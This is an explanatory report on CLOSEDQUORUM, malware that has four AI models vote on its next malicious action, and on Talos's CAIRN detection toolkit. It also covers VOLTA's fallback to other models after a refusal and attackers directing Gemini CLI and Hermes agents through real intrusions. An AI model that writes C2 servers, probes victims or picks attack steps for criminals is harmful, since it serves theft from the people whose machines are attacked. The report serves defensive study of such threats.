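# CLOSEDQUORUM, malware built to let four AI models choose its actions

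## What Cisco Talos published and the terms needed to follow it

CLOSEDQUORUM is a malicious Windows program that lets up to four commercial AI models choose its next action: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini. It prompts each model in turn to pick from a short list of actions, then carries out the one with the most votes. Its developer wrote it to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found and named the program and published an analysis of it on 22 September 2026. In that post, *The Closed Quorum*, Talos researcher Ryan Fetterman (2026) wrote that Talos had no confirmation that the program had been used in a real attack.

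Cisco Talos is the threat intelligence arm of Cisco, the American network equipment company. Its researchers study attacks, and Cisco builds what they learn into the products it sells. These include Snort, which inspects network traffic for signs of known attacks, and a service that looks for the internet domains from which attackers control malware. Talos also sells emergency help to organisations under attack. Its staff therefore see a great deal of malware, and their employer earns money by defending against it. That commercial interest is a reason to treat the word "first" with caution, though not to doubt the analysis, whose gaps Fetterman openly acknowledges.

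Fetterman wrote both posts that Talos published that day. One describes CLOSEDQUORUM, and the other, *Introducing CAIRN* (2026), announces CAIRN, a free toolkit for finding malware that involves AI. CLOSEDQUORUM is the first CAIRN find that Talos chose to share, with more to follow, so the post about it also demonstrates the toolkit. Fetterman warned that CAIRN's finds could be anything from an experiment to a sophisticated active campaign. His purpose was to study how attackers are starting to use AI, not to rank the finds by danger.

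### How an ordinary implant gets its orders

Talos classifies CLOSEDQUORUM as an implant, meaning malware that stays on a compromised machine and acts there for an attacker. The person who runs the attack is the operator. An operator may buy an implant from another criminal instead of writing it, but still needs a way to direct it.

Command and control, or C2, is the set of techniques attackers use to communicate with the systems they control inside a victim's network. This definition comes from MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. Attackers usually use a C2 server, a computer that the implant contacts over the internet.

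IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a break-in from early 2026 that shows the whole cycle. The gang behind it makes its money from extortion, by copying out large amounts of a victim's data and locking files with ransomware. The break-in began when someone fell for ClickFix, a trick that gets people to run a malicious command on their own computer. The gang then used this access to bring in more malware, including a script that IBM's researchers named Slopoly. Every 30 seconds, Slopoly sent the gang's server the computer's name, the user's name and the level of access it had. Every 50 seconds, it checked the server for a new command, ran any it found and sent back the result. The gang kept its access to the server it had infected for more than a week.

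The operator makes all the decisions in this arrangement. IBM's researchers could read the script but not learn what the gang had done with it, because they never recovered the commands. NodeSnake, another implant from the same break-in, accepts up to eight numbered commands, such as downloading and running a program, setting itself up to stay on the machine, or shutting down. A human operator may therefore also choose from a menu, although one of NodeSnake's commands runs any instruction the operator types. In CLOSEDQUORUM, the models choose from the menu instead of the operator.

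Defenders target the C2 server because much of an attack depends on it. An implant needs a way to find the server, usually a domain name or a numerical internet address. Anyone who learns that address can search a network for machines contacting it and block the traffic. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) explains that defenders also add such addresses to shared lists of threats, so one victim's discovery protects others.

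Investigators can go further and seize the servers or domains, which cuts off many implants at once. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* reports that between March and May 2025 the company identified more than 394,000 Windows computers infected with Lumma, a program that steals passwords and other data. Microsoft and law enforcement agencies then acted against about 2,300 domains, which cut off the malware's communications with its victims without anyone having to clean each computer.

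The method was still in use a few months before Talos published. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that European and North American authorities spent a week in June 2026 acting jointly against the infrastructure behind malware that its makers offered to other criminals as a service. The targets were StealC and Amadey, which Microsoft had linked to over 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* reports that Microsoft disrupted more than 200 C2 servers.

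MITRE lists ways attackers get around this, such as generating thousands of possible server addresses, keeping backup channels for when the main one fails, and sending orders through popular websites so that the traffic looks normal. All of these protect the route from the operator to the implant. CLOSEDQUORUM has no such route, because its decisions come from AI companies' servers, which thousands of legitimate programs also contact every day.

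### Models, keys and webhooks

A large language model (LLM, or simply "model") is an AI system that reads text and writes text in reply. Most people use one through a chat window, while programs use an application programming interface (API). The program sends a request in a set format to an internet address and receives an answer in a format it can process. The companies that sell this access are called providers. DeepSeek and Mistral sell access to models that share their names, while Alibaba's models are called Qwen and Google's are called Gemini.

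Each request includes an API key, a secret string the provider uses to identify and bill the account. Anyone who runs CLOSEDQUORUM therefore needs working keys, but the copy Talos examined had only placeholders for them.

Each model receives text describing its role and the options, and returns a short text naming one of them. It does not act directly on the victim's computer. Conventional code that the developer put in the program beforehand copies passwords out of a browser, and it would do the same thing if a person or a random number generator had picked the word "steal".

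The stolen data leaves by a webhook, a web address to which a program can post messages. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Webhook* describes webhooks as a simple way to send data out without the recipient having to keep requesting it, and names the chat service Discord among the many that offer them. CLOSEDQUORUM's webhook is meant to lead to the attacker's own Discord server. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* reports that the malware is designed to send the models' decisions and stated reasons there along with the stolen data. The operator can therefore follow what the malware is doing, but Talos found no built-in way for the operator to send it orders in reply.

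The phrase "no C2 server" can therefore mislead. Fetterman claimed that the implant, once installed, doesn't need further commands from a human or instructions from a dedicated server that the attacker runs. Someone still has to get it onto the victim's machine, buy or steal the keys, and keep a Discord channel open to collect the proceeds.

### Malware written with AI and malware that queries it

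The term "AI malware" covers both malware written by AI and malware that uses AI while it runs. Slopoly is an example of the first, older kind. IBM judged from its extensive comments and tidy variable names that a language model had probably written it, but people controlled it, as with any other implant, and it used no AI once it reached the victim. CLOSEDQUORUM is the second kind because it contacts models while it runs, regardless of who or what wrote its code.

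Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) covered two other malware programs, PromptFlux and PromptSteal, that Google's security researchers had described that November. Both use language models to change their behaviour during an attack, for instance by having a model write new malicious code on demand.

Malware that a model only helped write needs no API key and sends nothing to an AI company, so a provider cannot disable it once it is written. Malware that relies on a provider's model while it runs needs a connection, an account and a usable answer from the model, and it leaves traces of these in its file and on the network.

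Talos's term "AI-integrated malware" covers more than malware that queries a model. Fetterman defined it to include malware that uses AI systems as a working part, targets them or exploits them. One of CAIRN's searches, for example, looks for text that an attacker has planted in a file to persuade an AI scanner that the file is harmless. Such a file may never contact a model. CLOSEDQUORUM belongs to the narrower group that queries models, but a count of AI-integrated malware in Talos's sense also includes the other kinds.

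### A file rather than an attack

Some press coverage implied more than the evidence supports. The headline of Infobae's *Cisco Talos descubrió un malware que consulta a cuatro IA para decidir* (2026) said that the malware consults four AIs to decide "its attacks" without humans. The title alone of TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) could also easily lead readers to think that the malware had already been used against victims.

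Talos researchers studied a file by static analysis, which means examining a program's code without running it. Fetterman could confirm in detail from the code how the program is meant to collect votes and act on them. He did not observe the whole process from start to finish because the file contained dummy keys and a dummy webhook address. The articles under both headlines are more careful than the headlines themselves. Infobae reported that the sample does not function and that Talos had found no evidence of real victims. TechSpot reported that Talos could not determine whether anyone had used the tool against real targets. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) gave the same caveat in its second sentence.

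Security researchers say malware is "in the wild" when attackers are using it against real victims, rather than when it exists only as a file someone has found or as a laboratory demonstration. Slopoly was in the wild, because IBM's researchers found it on an infected server during a ransomware attack. Nobody has shown that CLOSEDQUORUM is in the wild. Static analysis is good evidence of what a developer intended and of what the code would do with a given answer, but it can't establish how four commercial models would reply to a request for help with a theft.

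People who accept these facts can still disagree about how much the discovery matters. Fetterman sees it as a change in kind, because AI had so far made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale while a person stayed in charge. He uses CLOSEDQUORUM as an example of what he calls effort displacement, in which software takes over a whole phase of the attack and can continue it while the operator sleeps. He also called it "an early and limited example", so his claim is more about how attacks are changing than about this one program.

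A sceptic would point out that the developer wrote the theft functions and fixed the options in advance, so the models only choose among a handful of words, which ordinary code could also do. The security company Recorded Future argues more generally in *AI Malware* that attackers use AI mostly to speed up familiar work, and that article headlines often imply much more.

The two readings differ on three questions: whether the program works and has been used, whether it is new, and who benefits from its reliance on commercial AI services. Fetterman makes a narrower claim of novelty than most of the coverage, saying that CLOSEDQUORUM is, to Talos's knowledge, the first publicly documented Windows implant to hand this kind of control to models. Requests to DeepSeek or Google can look like the traffic of any office that uses AI, which helps an attacker avoid notice, but the attacker then depends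 on companies that can refuse the requests or close the account.

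## How the malware lets four models choose its next step

CLOSEDQUORUM is a 64-bit Windows program written in Go, a programming language from Google that plenty of ordinary software uses. The file is 16.4 megabytes. Go files tend to be large because the language packs almost everything a program needs into one file. The unusual part of CLOSEDQUORUM is a loop in which it asks the models what to do, counts their answers, acts on the result and then asks again. Fetterman worked this out from the code and did not see a complete run. Fetterman also found a range of ordinary implant functions and wrote that these are not what makes the program unique.

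The name CLOSEDQUORUM describes the malware's decision loop. A quorum is the minimum number of members a group needs before it can act, and this group is closed because no human takes part.

### What the program asks

Before the first vote, the malware collects the infected computer's name and Windows version and checks whether the malware has administrator rights, according to a security bulletin from the consulting firm Ankura (2026). Windows stops programs without those rights from making many changes or reading some stored secrets.

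Accounts differ slightly on what the program collects and when. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ уже голосует за атаку. DeepSeek стал частью автономного хакерского импланта*, adds the system's architecture and number of processors, and writes that the program gathers these facts before each round. According to *CLOSEDQUORUM and CAIRN Mark the First Reported Autonomous AI C2 Implant*, a summary of Talos's analysis by the IT company Capstone Technologies Group, the program gathers them once, at the start, and reuses them in every request. Only the process to target changes from round to round. Capstone's account is more specific and so probably more reliable, though both are second-hand. If it is right, the models answer almost the same question in every round.

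The program sends its request to one provider after another. Fetterman wrote "up to four" because only active models vote, so an operator with keys for two providers would presumably get two votes. The models do not debate, and he described their verdicts as independent.

SC Media reports that the program expects each model to answer in JSON, a common way of writing data as labelled fields. Ordinary code counts the votes, so it needs to find the chosen action in the expected place. A model casts no vote if it refuses to help or if it answers in the wrong format, even when its choice is clear.

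CLOSEDQUORUM may send its Qwen prompts through OpenRouter rather than directly to Alibaba. Talos's advice to defenders, quoted by Decipher, lists DeepSeek, OpenRouter, Mistral, Gemini and Discord as services that legitimate programs may also contact. The list has OpenRouter where one would expect Qwen. The Indian Express' *What is Volta-Autodoxer, new AI-enhanced malware profiling victims for hackers in seconds?*, an article about another of Talos's finds, explains that OpenRouter is a gateway through which a program can send prompts to many AI providers. CLOSEDQUORUM could therefore reach Qwen through an OpenRouter account, which would explain Talos's list. But this is a guess based on one sentence about legitimate software, and Fetterman's own list of the four providers names Qwen.

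### Four options, one of them empty

The models choose between four actions: steal, inject, persist and move.

"Steal" serves the program's main purpose. It starts three thefts at once, taking Windows login credentials from the computer's memory, passwords saved in the Chrome, Edge and Firefox browsers, and data from MetaMask, Exodus and Ethereum cryptocurrency wallets. A model can't vote for just one of the three.

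"Inject" runs malicious code inside another program's process, which helps to hide it. According to Capstone Technologies Group, the models write no code and only pick an option and supply some parameters for it. Al Bayan's *لا تحتاج إلى هاكر.. برمجية خبيثة تستعين بـ4 نماذج ذكاء اصطناعي للهجوم* likewise reports that the models select from capabilities already built into the malware and do not plan an attack freely. Decipher and Ankura both write that "inject" generates the code, which readers could easily take to mean that an AI model writes it during the attack. PromptFlux, a program from 2025, does have a model write new code on demand, so in this respect CLOSEDQUORUM gives its models less to do.

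"Persist" keeps the implant on the computer so that the attacker still has access after a restart. Ankura reports that the program disguises the entries it creates for this purpose as Windows Update.

"Move" means spreading to other computers on the same network. The models can vote for it, but the copy Talos examined has no code to carry it out. The developer may have planned to write that code later or may have left it out of this build.

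This gap probably explains why reports disagree about the number of options. Help Net Security and Infobae describe a menu of three, without "move", while Decipher, Ankura and the Russian magazine Xakep list four. The shorter list is a fair summary of what the sample can do but a slightly wrong description of the vote, since a model can also vote for "move", which the sample can't carry out.

The four options don't include stopping or doing nothing. By contrast, the human operator of NodeSnake, the implant from the break-in that IBM investigated, can order it to shut down. A model can refuse to take part only by not answering. The program then uses the other models' answers, so a refusal counts as an abstention rather than a vote against.

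### How the program counts the votes

The vote is decided by plurality, so the action with the most votes wins even if it has no more than half of them. If the four votes split two, one and one, for example, the action with two votes wins without a majority. Antipov and Al Bayan both refer to a majority, but Decipher, whose account follows Talos's post closely, specifies a plurality.

In a tie for first place, the program follows DeepSeek. If DeepSeek refused, was unavailable or answered in the wrong format, the program follows Qwen, then Mistral, then Gemini. Infobae reports that the code declares the providers' keys in this order, and Antipov writes that DeepSeek gets the deciding vote because the program checks the answers in a fixed sequence. Together, these explanations suggest that DeepSeek may have priority because the developer happened to list it first, not because the developer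 thought it gave better advice.

Three invented rounds show how the rules work:

| Model | Clear winner | Two-two tie | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | persist | persist | refuses |
| Qwen | steal | steal | service unavailable |
| Mistral | steal | steal | wrong format |
| Gemini | inject | persist | refuses |
| Result | steal | persist | wait and ask again |

In the first round, Qwen and Mistral vote for "steal", DeepSeek for "persist" and Gemini for "inject", so "steal" wins over DeepSeek's choice. In the second round, Gemini switches to "persist" and the other votes stay the same. This ties the vote at two each, and DeepSeek's choice wins. In the third round, there are no votes to count.

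The tie rule always selects an action. With at most four voters, a tie for first place occurs only when the votes split two against two or when every model that answers picks a different action. In both cases, every model that answered, including the one highest in the order, voted for one of the tied actions.

DeepSeek's advantage is fairly large. Suppose all four models answer and each picks one of the four actions at random. Whatever DeepSeek picks, the other three models can vote in 64 different ways, and DeepSeek's choice wins in 43 of them. For each of the other models, the figure is 31 out of 64. Real models wouldn't choose at random, and given the same facts they might agree most of the time, in which case the tie rule would seldom matter. Still, when all four answer, the other three can overrule DeepSeek only if none of them votes for its choice and at least two agree on another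 action.

When only two models return usable answers, they either agree or tie, and in both cases the program does what the higher-ranked model chose. The highest-ranked model can be outvoted only when at least three models return usable answers.

### When no model gives a usable answer

In the third invented round, where none of the models agree, the program records the word "consensus" as its decision, according to Fetterman, quoted in Decipher. No action in the program corresponds to that word, so the program sleeps for a while and then asks the models again rather than falling back on a default action. Xakep describes the same behaviour when none of the answers fits the required format.

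The program therefore needs at least one model to cooperate before it does anything on the menu, and it seems to need only one. The fallback applies only if all the models fail, and a single vote is enough to win under plurality voting. Despite its name, CLOSEDQUORUM does not appear to have a quorum in the usual sense, where a committee with too few members present cannot make decisions.

### What the operator gets to see

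According to Xakep, the program sends a Discord message with the decision and the models' reasons before it acts. It sends any stolen data later, and SC Media reports that it encrypts the data first.

The operator gets advance notice of what the models have voted to do, such as injecting code, but has no built-in way to overrule the models if the decision seems wrong.

As far as the published rules show, the models' reasons only inform the operator. The program counts the chosen actions, and a carefully argued vote counts the same as a poorly argued one.

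### Why there are four providers

In the passage that Decipher quotes, Fetterman said that using four providers makes the program more likely to reach a decision even if one or two of them don't respond, or if a model hits a guardrail, a safety measure that makes models refuse harmful requests. On this view, the extra models are mostly backups. Fetterman was explaining what the design achieves, and the developer, whom Talos has not identified, may also have had other motives, such as getting better decisions by consulting several models.

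If providers failed independently and each gave a usable answer only half the time, using four instead of one would reduce failed rounds from one in two to one in sixteen, because a round would fail only when all four providers did.

It is reasonable to assume that the models' technical faults are independent, because a fault at Mistral's data centre has little to do with one at Google's. Refusals are much less likely to be independent, because all four models receive a similar request to help with a crime, and if one recognises it as such, the others may well do the same. So the design probably protects the malware better against outages than against refusals.

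### What the models decide and what the developer had already decided

In each round, a model picks one of four words, supplies any parameters and gives its reasons. The developer set everything else in advance: the facts the models receive, the wording of the question, the list of answers, the code that carries out three of them, the browsers and wallets to search, the rule for ties and the destination of the stolen data. Fetterman described this as reducing the decisions in one phase of an attack to a constrained set of choices.

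That constraint also lets the program act without a person to interpret the answers. If a model replied with an original plan, CLOSEDQUORUM would have no code to carry it out. A human operator who finds an unusual machine can devise a new command for it, but the models can only choose among the four existing options.

The program queries the models repeatedly, so their choices add up over several rounds. For example, they can have it set itself up to stay on the computer before it steals anything, or steal first and do that later. The models influence an attack mostly by choosing the order of these steps.

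## How Talos found it by searching file metadata

Fetterman found CLOSEDQUORUM with CAIRN (Cognitive Artifact Intelligence Research Network). A program that queries an AI model needs an address for its request, a prompt and an account to bill. Its developer usually writes much of this into the file, where it often stays as readable text. Fetterman calls such traces cognitive artifacts. They include prompts, providers' internet addresses and the fixed characters that begin many API keys. Infobae quotes him comparing them to fingerprints in an interview with WIRED. They are less distinctive than fingerprints, since any number of harmless programs can contain DeepSeek's address.

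### Searching records instead of files

Metadata is information about a file. People often upload suspicious programs to a scanning service, which checks them with antivirus software, extracts any readable text and may run them in a sandbox (an isolated computer where they can do no damage) to see what they do. CAIRN searches such records, including extracted text, sandbox behaviour and antivirus labels. A researcher using CAIRN doesn't need to download or run the file because someone else has already opened it and perhaps run it.

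An analyst can spend days taking apart a compiled program, while a computer can quickly search the metadata of many files at once. But the search only produces candidates. To learn how CLOSEDQUORUM counts its votes, Fetterman had to load the program into Ghidra, a free tool for studying compiled code.

### From filters to a map of related files

CAIRN begins with up to 24 filters, each of which looks for a different kind of trace. One looks for the addresses of AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, either in a file's text or among those the file contacted in a sandbox. CLOSEDQUORUM queries DeepSeek and Google's Gemini, so it should match this filter.

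Another filter looks for software that runs a model on the infected computer itself. Malware built this way wouldn't need a provider, so a search for providers' addresses alone could miss it.

A third filter looks for the format models use to call other software, for example to open a file or run a command. Ordinary AI office assistants use the same format, so the filter flags a file only if it also contains terms associated with attacks.

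The candidates go into a database on the researcher's computer. As each one arrives, CAIRN automatically sorts it into one of three tiers using rules written for YARA, a tool that malware researchers use to describe and search for suspicious patterns. CAIRN also classifies each sample by how it uses AI, using a list of types that Talos drew up in advance.

CAIRN then groups related samples, partly by meaning, so it can match two prompts with the same request in different words. It also draws a graph, in which lines join samples that share a feature such as the account that uploaded them, an internet domain, an AI provider or an import hash (a short code calculated from the list of outside functions a program uses). Some of these links are much stronger evidence than others. Two files with the same import hash may well be versions of one program, but using DeepSeek may be the only thing two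 files have in common.

Fetterman, quoted by Help Net Security, says a typical hunt combines widening the search to find unknown samples, following links from those already found and looking for patterns across the whole collection. CAIRN also includes instructions that let an AI agent do this work and report the results in a standard form.

Links between samples can show how a technique spreads. For example, Talos traced one kind of text aimed at AI scanners from a security instructor to unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild.

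### Three tiers and an imaginary file

CAIRN puts a file in the first tier if it contains traces of AI, and in the second if the combination of traces suggests that the AI has a working role in an attack. The third tier is only for files that match a confirmed, named malware family, which is a group of files that are versions of the same program.

Suppose someone uploads a Windows program called InvoiceHelper, and the scanning service finds DeepSeek's address in the program's text. The provider filter picks it up, and the rules place it in the first tier. So far, it could just be a small business tool that uses a model to read invoices.

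At this point, a provider's address is weak evidence that a file is malicious. As a made-up example, suppose 10,000 files in a collection contain the address and 20 of them are malicious. Anyone who treated the address as proof would be wrong about 499 of every 500 files.

If InvoiceHelper's text also included a prompt for a model to choose between stealing data and spreading to other computers, and the sandbox had recorded the program opening the browser's saved-password store, the combination would fit the second tier. It would be much harder to explain innocently, although a security researcher might have written the program as a demonstration.

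Second-tier rules will still catch some harmless files. If they matched 18 of the 20 malicious files and 1% of the harmless ones, they would flag about 118 files, of which only 15% would be malicious. An analyst can realistically examine 118 files, but not 10,000. The tiers are most useful for deciding which files to examine.

InvoiceHelper reaches the third tier only if it matches a family that researchers have already confirmed. A rule based on the earlier CLOSEDQUORUM sample might detect it if it were a new version of that malware, but no rule would exist for an entirely new program until someone had studied it and written one. The most original malware is therefore likely to start in the lower tiers, among the false alarms.

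A high tier also doesn't mean that a program is advanced or dangerous, because researchers can be quite sure what a program is even if they regard it as an experiment. CAIRN's third tier is for named families, and PromptFlux, which has a model write new code on demand, is one. But on Recorded Future's separate scale for how far attackers have got in using AI, PromptFlux rates only Level 1, "Experimenting".

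### Nine families and about 20 new samples

Fetterman reviewed the known cases of AI-integrated malware, expecting to find dozens. According to Infobae, he found nine families, several of them proofs of concept, which researchers write to show that something is possible. After months of work with CAIRN, he had another 20 samples that nobody had publicly reported. His search went back to July 2025, when Ukraine's national computer emergency team reported a program called LAMEHUG.

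Al Bayan also reports about 20 additional samples and says Talos found them while developing and testing CAIRN. This only weakly confirms the number, because both outlets may have taken it from the same interview or Talos statement.

The nine are families and the 20 are samples, meaning individual files, so the two figures can't be added to give 29 kinds of AI-integrated malware. One family can have many samples. Talos examined several from CLOSEDQUORUM alone, including development versions and the public copy. The 20 samples could represent 20 new families or only a few. Infobae reports that Talos has confirmed further families it has not yet described, so the number of families is more than nine.

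*Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) later identified one of Talos's other finds as VOLTA, a Windows program that steals passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and a wide range of personal data. VOLTA then sends a profile of the victim to a model and asks which of the victim's assets would be worth most to a thief. It starts with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If the reply looks like a refusal, it tries Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and then Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. VOLTA needs an answer from only one model, so it doesn't hold a vote.

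VOLTA shows why it is useful for CAIRN to have many filters, since such a program can carry many different traces. Fetterman could see the names of the three models, the order in which VOLTA tries them and the prompt, which is 240 words long according to The Indian Express. The developer did not use a ready-made software library for contacting models, so a search for such libraries alone would have missed VOLTA. But the file still contained the address of OpenRouter, the gateway through which VOLTA reaches all three models.

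Help Net Security's *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (2026) adds that VOLTA has six slots for a buyer's own settings, including API keys. Fetterman took this as a sign that the developer sells customised copies. If so, every sale could produce a new sample, so the number of samples could rise quickly without anyone inventing a new kind of malware.

VOLTA's existence, like CLOSEDQUORUM's, doesn't show that anyone has attacked a victim with it. The Indian Express says this is unclear, and TechRadar's *This new Windows malware steals all your data* notes that Talos did not say where it found the program or how many devices it had infected.

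### What the search can miss

Harmless software is the most obvious source of error, and Talos addresses it mainly through CAIRN's second tier. Fetterman similarly advises defenders trying to spot CLOSEDQUORUM on an infected machine to look for suspicious combinations of behaviour instead of blocking AI providers' addresses.

Malware that hides its text is harder to find this way, and malware developers have long encrypted or scrambled the text in their programs. Fetterman wrote that attackers "inevitably" leave these traces behind. A program that queries a model does have to assemble a request and send it somewhere, but that request may not be readable in the stored file. Sandbox records help somewhat, since a program that conceals an address may still contact it while running. However, a sandbox records only what the program does during one run, which may end before the program contacts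 a model.

CAIRN is therefore better at finding developers who made little effort to hide what they were doing. This may partly explain why so much of the known AI-integrated malware looks experimental. Talos has also published the toolkit on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This lets other researchers check and improve the search, but malware developers can read the filters too, so the filters may become less effective.

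CAIRN also depends on someone having submitted a file for scanning. If the attacker runs all the AI work on their own server, the victim may never receive a file that contains a prompt or a provider's address. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes such a campaign. The attackers' tool is also called Cairn but is unrelated to Talos's toolkit. It lets a model choose and carry out each step of a break-in. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found that attackers had run it from a server in Hong Kong against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. The attackers gained access to, or took data from, 10 of them.

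Those are 10 real victims of AI-driven attacks, but a search for malware files might have found no sign of them. CLOSEDQUORUM adds to the count of samples but has no confirmed victims. A few malware families can also account for many attacks. Lumma, the password stealer that Microsoft helped to disrupt, was a single family that infected hundreds of thousands of computers.

Talos doesn't treat finding malware as proof that it works. According to the notes for *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, an episode of its podcast Beers with Talos, establishing whether any of this malware works takes considerably more investigation. Al Bayan reports that the researchers consider AI-integrated malware to be still at an early and largely experimental stage.

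The small numbers also make it difficult to judge how quickly this malware is developing. Infobae reports Talos's view that in less than a year AI went from an optional feature of an attack to directing one without a human operator. Nine families and about 20 further samples are limited evidence for that, especially since what researchers find depends on where they look. In VOLTA, which Talos described more than five weeks after CLOSEDQUORUM, the AI is an optional addition to a conventional password stealer. The dates of the two posts don't establish which program came first, but the use of AI as an optional feature has clearly not disappeared.

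## The view that software is taking over the attacker's work

Fetterman takes CLOSEDQUORUM seriously more because it could save the operator time than because its models make good decisions. He contrasts effort displacement, in which software takes over the attacker's work, with the speed and scale that AI had already brought attackers, such as quicker phishing messages and more variants of the same malicious code. In those earlier uses, a person still chose the targets, directed the tools and guided the attack. CLOSEDQUORUM's developer tried to remove that person from the phase that begins once the implant is on a victim's computer.

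### Speeding up a phase and handing it over

An operator with 200 infected computers might have to make five decisions about each one. At three minutes per decision, that takes 50 hours. An AI assistant that halves the time per decision reduces the total to 25 hours, but another 200 computers would add another 25. If the software makes the decisions, the operator spends no time on them, however many computers are infected.

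An ordinary implant such as Slopoly also causes delay, because however often it checks for commands, it has nothing to run until a person leaves one. Fetterman pointed out that attention and working hours limit a human operator, but not software that can run a phase by itself.

The operator would still have plenty to do. Selling or using stolen passwords, for example, takes longer the more victims there are, so handing one phase to software only moves the bottleneck to another. Routine decisions are still good ones to hand over, because they take time but little skill. On this argument, it is not a serious objection that CLOSEDQUORUM's models make only simple choices.

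### Why a short list of choices helps

A model with free control of a break-in has to keep track of what it has tried, write commands that suit an unfamiliar computer and detect when they fail. It can fail at any of these tasks, and a person may then have to step in. CLOSEDQUORUM's fixed menu avoids most of these problems. A bad choice may waste a round or start a theft at a bad time, but it can't introduce a faulty command because it can only trigger existing code.

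Fetterman's wider argument depends on whether attackers want to hand work to software and whether the software can do it. Several operations from 2026 provide evidence on both points.

### AI under a person's direction

A month before the CLOSEDQUORUM post, Talos described a Chinese-speaking criminal group it calls UAT-10147, which breaks into web servers. Baccio wrote in the Talos newsletter issue *is cyber missing the marque* that the group uses AI to draw up playbooks, automate break-ins and develop malware. That malware includes SPECTRE, which *UAT-10147 deploys SPECTRE* (Chen, 2026) describes as an implant with C2 for more than one operating system. AI may have helped write parts of SPECTRE, but the implant takes commands in the usual way.

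The group had a list of about 170,000 web addresses to attack. ETV Bharat's *चीनी हैकर्स का नया साइबर अटैक* (2026) claims in its headline that the hackers captured 170,000 servers, but its text describes the addresses only as a target list. Confirmed successes are far fewer. According to Eatransform's *中国語圏ハッカー集団UAT-10147、AIで攻撃を全工程自動化* (2026), Talos confirmed one case in which the group broke into a website with PentestGPT, an AI tool for testing security. Talos found no evidence that the group had exploited any weakness that a second AI tool, DeepAudit, found, and thought the group might have been using DeepAudit to check its own servers.

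Better figures came in December, when Talos published a study of 6,360 files from a server the group had left exposed. ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* (2026) reports that the logs cover scans of more than 650,000 systems and that over 200 of the files show strong signs of AI help. The group ran commands on 24 of 13,028 machines with one kind of server-management software, or about one in 540, and ran code on 18 servers of another kind. In both cases it used old flaws for which fixes already existed.

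UAT-10147 supports the part of Fetterman's argument about speed and scale. With AI, one operator could quickly try a very wide range of systems. Talos found that the group used AI at many stages of its work, but using AI in a stage is different from leaving the whole stage to it. The group's success rate was also low, so its long target list is a poor measure of the damage done.

A Russian-speaking criminal who worked alone gave AI much more of the technical work. *Six Minutes to Compromise*, by TrendAI, the research arm of the security company Trend Micro, draws on 200 logs of his sessions with Gemini CLI, a Google tool that lets a model run commands on a computer. The logs run from 19 March to 21 April 2026. TrendAI calls him the "Patriot Bait" actor, after a wider campaign of fraud and theft. His botnet, a group of infected computers he controlled, consisted of eight machines in a dental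 clinic.

He typed requests in Russian, such as asking which machines were online or what files were on the doctor's computer, and the model sent the commands. The model also wrote the server software, installed it and fixed the errors. He wrote 11% of the text in the logs and the model wrote the rest. TrendAI presents this as him doing 11% of the work, but the amount of text is a poor measure of work, because a one-line order to search the doctor's computer matters more to a crime than a page of code does.

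The six minutes in TrendAI's title are the time the model took to set up a new C2 server. The attacker gave the instruction at 12:42, and the server was running by 12:48. But when he came back from a break at 14:20, the model reported that none of the infected computers had connected to it. By 15:12 it had identified the cause and told him to shut down the old server. He did so at 15:22, and the computers reconnected. Moving them to the new server took two hours and 40 minutes in total, and he was away for most of the first hour and a half.

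This timeline is good evidence for Fetterman's view of the human operator as a bottleneck. The model could build a server in minutes, but the botnet then sat idle until the operator returned. The timeline is weaker evidence that attackers have removed the bottleneck. The operator still decided what to do next, and when the model refused a request, such as one for a self-spreading program, he gave up and set it another task.

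### Agents left to work alone

An agent here is a model connected to software that lets it take many steps towards a goal, reading the result of each before choosing the next. Hermes is a free agent that people install to manage email and do chores. It normally asks permission before running a risky command, but users can turn this off.

Someone left the Hermes AI agent running unattended during a break-in at Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026), in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, examined 585 files that the operator had left exposed on a server in July 2026. Five of them record the agent's work. The agent assessed ways to gain fuller control of ministry computers, listed files and went through a folder of personnel records dating back to 2012. The researchers found no evidence that any data had left the network.

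The operator had got into the ministry before the agent started, and had prepared scripts for particular internal systems and a password list based on the abbreviations of the ministry's departments. The Hacker News' *Hacker Runs Hermes AI Agent Unattended for Post-Exploitation at Thai Finance Ministry* (2026) concluded that the human did the work that required knowledge of the target, while the agent did the repetitive work. Nothing in the files shows the agent choosing the target or finding a new vulnerability. Hunt.io and Diachenko wrote that Hermes largely drove the attack, but five logs of exploration are not enough to establish that, since most of the other files are tools the operator had gathered or built.

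Even so, software did part of the attacker's work inside a real victim's network, in roughly the phase that CLOSEDQUORUM covers. A person could have typed the same commands, but nobody had to approve each one. Attackers don't always want software that works around the clock, however. An implant on the same server could be set to stay quiet outside chosen hours, to make detection less likely.

In another case, the agent picked its own targets. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported in July 2026 on a Chinese-speaking attacker who used Hermes with DeepSeek as its model and gave it orders through the messaging service Telegram. For one session in May, Unit 42 recovered an initial task but no later instructions. The attacker may have sent some that Unit 42 didn't recover, but the agent's recorded reasoning shows that it made the later decisions itself.

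The agent began with a product that had 84 installations on the internet, found one that looked vulnerable and failed to break in. It then abandoned the product as not worth more effort, compared 10 families of software and chose another, with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these and probed roughly 40. Three were running vulnerable versions, but the attack needed a page open to the public, and the pages the agent found required a login. The agent scanned more than 50 other systems without finding a way in.

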